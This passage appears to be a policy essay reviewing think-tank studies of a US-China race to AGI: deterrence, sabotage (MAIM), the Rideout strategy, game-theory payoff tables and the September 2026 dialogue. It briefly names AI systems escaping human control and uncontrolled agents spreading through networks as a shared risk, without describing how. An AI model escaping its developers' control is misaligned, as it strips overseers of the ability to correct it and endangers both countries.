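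CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the China specialist Jacob Stokes, assumes that AGI is built and examines what would then happen between the United States and China. Stokes makes no judgment about whether AGI will arrive. He concludes that a state that built AGI would not automatically become dominant. The state would still need to apply it to specific valuable tasks, and AGI would have to be cheaper or better than other ways of doing them.

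Missile defence shows how reaching AGI first could fail to bring lasting dominance. An AGI might design an interceptor that never misses, but if each interceptor cost $10 million and each enemy missile $2 million, stopping an attack would cost five times as much as launching it. The enemy could then overwhelm the system by building more missiles, so the interceptor would not change the balance of power much, despite being a great technical achievement.

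Stokes identifies five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries. It could raise economic growth, give one side more influence over the world's information, create new military capabilities, escape control on a large scale, or cause political upheaval. A country could gain or lose power through any of these. Loss of control would be a particular problem for the first-mover argument, because the first country to reach AGI might also be the first to lose control of it.

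Matan Chorev, a RAND vice president who was a senior official on the State Department's policy planning staff, also doubts that AI leadership will easily turn into power. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, he says the great powers will still depend on others for resources, components and markets. A country that needs foreign minerals to make its chips, or foreign customers to buy them, cannot dictate terms to everyone.

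But Chorev expects AI to widen the gap between emerging powers and the two leaders, the United States and China. He and his colleague Salman Ahmed mapped the capabilities that states need to gain power from AI, and found that no emerging power has the necessary combination of chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy. His view contradicts a common assumption that more and more countries will be able to act independently. If he is right, the United States and China could both become much more powerful than almost every other country without either dominating the other.

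### Nuclear deterrence and arms control

The essays that Perry World House and RAND jointly published in September 2025 are mostly about the danger of war, and their contributors disagree about its causes. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. A country with AGI could not rely on a first strike to destroy an enemy's whole arsenal, because it could never test such an attack under real conditions and the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off any network. Fearon also does not expect a perfect defence against the missiles that survived.

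A first strike would have to destroy almost all of the enemy's nuclear weapons to be worth attempting. If a country had 500 warheads and an attack destroyed 99% of them, five would remain, and each could destroy much of a city. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead from AGI could not safely invade another nuclear power. He worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves. Neither danger depends much on which country gets AGI first.

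Fearon's argument is a strong reply to the claim that AGI would let one country conquer all the others, but it does less to rule out other kinds of dominance. Nuclear weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from falling behind economically and then collapsing, and they might not prevent a country with AGI from controlling the world's most important industries. They also protect a country's own territory much more reliably than they protect its friends. Even if China were safe from invasion, a conventional military advantage from AGI could decide a war over Taiwan for either side.

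Karl Mueller stresses in the same volume, as Mitre did in his Senate testimony, that mistaken beliefs can be dangerous. A government that wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may attack first. Fearon and Mueller can both be right, because AGI might leave nuclear deterrence intact and still cause a nuclear crisis if enough officials believed that the first country to build it would rule the world.

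Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states miscalculate because they are unsure what their rivals can do. She therefore thinks a faster, more open race could be more stable, and that AGI itself might help governments predict events and understand one another. Brundage, who forecast that AI could do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, argues that speed is the problem because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

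Their editors note that the answer partly depends on whether competition makes governments less open. Competition usually does, because a state racing for a decisive weapon has good reason to hide how close it is. Kreps's fast and transparent race would be safer than a slow and secretive one, but a fast and secretive race seems more likely than either. It would combine the dangers she and Brundage describe. The badly contained tests of 2026 also support Brundage's claim about cutting corners, at least for companies.

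The contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control would not work well for AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that inspectors can look for nuclear facilities because these are distinctive and have a narrow range of uses. Military and civilian AI often run on the same chips and use the same models, so inspectors could tell them apart only by examining a country's most valuable commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

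One proposed alternative is a cartel of leading states and AI companies that would make military AI recognisable through watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as better-paid government contracts and access to markets closed to non-members. The proposal might help with ordinary military products, which governments buy in large numbers and use openly. It seems much less suited to a secret AGI project, because the state running it would have no reason to label its work.

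### Stopping a rival, or surviving the race

Some analysts think rivals would not allow any state to achieve dominance through AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since every state knows this, in theory none would try. The idea is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

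MAIM is compatible with most of the first-mover argument and contradicts only its premise about sabotage. It also depends on conditions that nuclear deterrence did not require. A government has to notice the dangerous project in time, distinguish it from ordinary commercial research and damage it badly enough to matter, all without starting a larger war. A nuclear attack is obvious without much intelligence work, but an AI project close to success may look much like one that is several years behind.

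Stokes recommends preparing for something similar, even though he doubts that AGI would bring automatic dominance. He wants the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Soon after publishing the report, he said at an online event that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such an intervention.

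These recommendations are compatible with Stokes's doubts, because an exercise takes few resources and even a small chance of Chinese dominance would be serious. Planning to steal AGI also makes sense only if it can be copied, and in that case China's lead might not last anyway. The larger problem is that planning to stop China would look threatening to Beijing, which could use the same reasoning to plan attacks on American data centres. Stokes balances these measures with diplomacy, and wants channels for discussing AGI with both China and American allies.

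In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) start from the danger of such attacks and propose a way to get through the race without a disaster. They specify that the strategy is not meant to win the race or slow progress. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and would develop ways to counter new Chinese weapons based on AI. An attack would then be less likely to succeed, and American leaders would have less reason to panic when China made a breakthrough.

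"Rideout" is an old term from nuclear strategy for the ability to absorb an attack without having to respond at once. On the RAND podcast, Mueller compared the AGI transition to the period between the 1950s, when each superpower feared a disarming surprise attack, and the late 1960s, when both had weapons that could survive one. Crises became less intense because leaders no longer had to respond at once. Frelinger, who began his career as a nuclear analyst, called time "an asset".

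The paper proposing the Rideout strategy compares the AGI race to taking a boat down unmapped rapids. The current carries everyone forward, governments can steer only a little, and a crew that thinks only about speed may not reach the end. Mueller had set out much of the reasoning in his 2025 chapter, which divided ways of preventing attacks on AI projects into protection, threats of retaliation, and rewards for restraint. He warned that retaliation is hard to threaten credibly when an attack is covert and nobody can prove who did it. That makes protection more attractive, and it became the centre of the Rideout strategy.

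Rideout conflicts with MAIM because mutual sabotage requires each side's data centres to remain vulnerable, while Frelinger and Mueller want to make American ones more resilient. If China did the same, neither country could easily stop the other from reaching AGI. This would be acceptable if AGI brought only a limited advantage, but very dangerous if the first country to reach it could dominate the rest. The nuclear comparison is also incomplete, because a data centre that survives an attack, unlike a missile, can't be used to retaliate. The United States would still need other weapons to deter China, and those would have to remain effective against whatever AGI produced.

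Others at RAND are working on the same problem. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game about when competitors might attack each other's AI industries and how their beliefs about AGI's timing affect the risks they take. Its designers treat the lessons of the first few games as hypotheses, which is appropriate because players do not face the consequences of a real war.

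In their Foreign Affairs essay, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman would rather prepare for several possible worlds than choose one of these strategies now. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether advances will be easy to copy, and whether China is racing. If each question has two answers, there are eight combinations. The first-mover argument needs superintelligence that is hard to copy, which is true in only two of them. The case for speed is strongest in the one where China is also racing, because otherwise the United States could be more careful. Counting combinations does not show how likely each one is, but a national strategy that planned only for that one would be assuming the answers to all three questions.

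### A game-theory model of the race

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. RAND strategists used it in the early nuclear age, and Root (2026) applies it to the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. RAND had published another study of the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma in late 2025.

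The table shows how such a game works, using invented points rather than Root's figures. In each box, the first number is the American result and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 points by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 point by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice. Both countries therefore sabotage and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. This is an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing only its own decision. Root's first model has the same structure. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

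He then adds wonder weapons. Suppose that in the invented game, a country also gains such a weapon if it sabotages a cooperating rival, and that the weapon gives its owner 10 points and takes 10 from the rival. Sabotaging a cooperating rival now brings 14 points instead of 4, and being sabotaged while cooperating brings −10 instead of 0. Sabotage was already the better choice, so the equilibrium is the same, but each side has more to gain from sabotage and much more to lose by trusting the other.

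Repeating a prisoner's dilemma often makes cooperation easier, because a country that cheats can expect punishment in later rounds. Suppose both countries cooperate until one cheats, after which both sabotage for the rest of the game. The table gives the average total for a country that always cooperates and for one that cheats in the first round.

| | Always cooperate | Cheat at once |
|---|---|---|
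| 80% chance of another round | 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 | 4 + (0.8 × 1) ÷ 0.2 = 8 |
| 20% chance of another round | 3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75 | 4 + (0.2 × 1) ÷ 0.8 = 4.25 |
| 80% chance, with a wonder weapon | 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 | 14 + (0.8 × 1) ÷ 0.2 = 18 |

In a repeated game, cooperation pays only when the game will probably continue for a long time and the gain from cheating is modest. A race to AGI may meet neither condition. Root finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse. One possible reason is that if both sides expect AGI soon, they have little time left to punish cheating.

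RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* studies this effect in a separate model. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry, then repeatedly chooses whether to keep an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret until AGI arrives. In the model, inspections discourage cheating at first but become less effective as AGI approaches. Eventually, only consequences that continue after AGI arrives can discourage it. For example, countries caught cheating might be excluded from an agreement to share AGI's economic benefits, though a country that had achieved dominance could ignore this penalty.

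Root also considers preemptive strikes, which make the situation even less stable. A country that expects an attack has a reason to attack first, which gives its rival a reason to attack even earlier. War can start this way even if neither side wants it.

Shared danger is the only addition that could help the two countries cooperate. Root considers risks that threaten both, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that does not do what its makers intended, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. In the original version of the invented game, if failing to cooperate carried a 4% chance of a catastrophe that took 50 points from each country, each would lose an average of 2 points (0.04 × 50) in every box except the one where both cooperate.

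| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| United States sabotages | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Each country now does best by doing what the other does. The obstacle to cooperation is therefore distrust rather than the temptation to gain by sabotaging a cooperative rival. If China cooperates, the United States gets 3 points by cooperating and 2 by sabotaging, but if China sabotages, the United States is better off sabotaging too. With these numbers, the United States should cooperate if it is more than 50% sure that China will.

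Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is this kind of trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. They reason that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous, and so has reason to avoid one. A rival might go to war to prevent its own defeat, the developers might lose control of the system, and the winner's power might undermine liberal democracy at home.

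Whether they are right depends on how large the shared danger is and whether both governments believe in it. In the invented game, cheating on a cooperating rival gains 1 point, so cooperation makes sense only if the expected loss from a catastrophe is greater than 1 point, which requires a chance of catastrophe above 2%. If American leaders put the chance at 1%, they will prefer sabotage whether or not China cooperates. Chinese leaders who put it at 4% will then sabotage as well, because they know the Americans will. Cooperation can therefore depend on an argument about loss of control that looks purely technical.

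The choice of points determines most of these results, so a model cannot show that the United States and China are in one game or the other. Treating each country as a single player is also a considerable simplification. American AI companies compete with one another and have aims that conflict with Washington's, and a president who wanted to cooperate might not get them to comply. Root's model is still useful because it shows which belief would have to change. Telling both sides how much they would gain from cooperation does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, but convincing them that they share a serious danger might.

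### The US-China dialogue of September 2026

Few people expected much from diplomacy in early 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In June, Ferguson wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that there was still little sign of an arms-control agreement. He described two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers, and said that only money and physical limits were holding them back.

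After another summit, the United States announced on 25 September regular talks, which it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and a channel for AI incidents. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November but had not announced any limit on the AI either could build.

Analysts had been suggesting uses for such talks for more than a year. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) examined Mitre and Predd's five problems and found the clearest common interest in keeping weapons of mass destruction away from non-experts and in dealing with AI systems that act on their own. Neither country gains if a terrorist makes a virus or if an uncontrolled agent spreads through both countries' networks. On wonder weapons, the paper found incentives for competition and conflict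 as well as cooperation.

An incident channel fits this analysis because it starts where the two countries' interests overlap most. It could also reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps, and would give leaders a little more of the time Frelinger wants for them. The same RAND paper suggested building on a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was easy to make because neither military wanted to hand that decision to AI. Limits on AGI research would require much larger concessions from both countries.

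Other analysts wanted the talks to go further. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify them. It was responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Stokes was more cautious. He thought rivalry and the need to coordinate would remain in tension, and he wanted officials to manage that tension without hoping that either would disappear.

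The dialogue is therefore weak evidence that either government has given up on being first. Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, was still warning in October about the risk of not being first, and two countries that intend to win can agree to warn each other about accidents. RAND's model of restraint suggests that the first sign of a more ambitious agreement would appear in domestic policy. A government cannot prove to a rival that its companies are keeping a promise if it does not know what they are doing, so it would first need registers of large computing facilities, audits and mandatory incident reports. The White House accord of 29 September is non-binding and contains very little that Beijing could verify.
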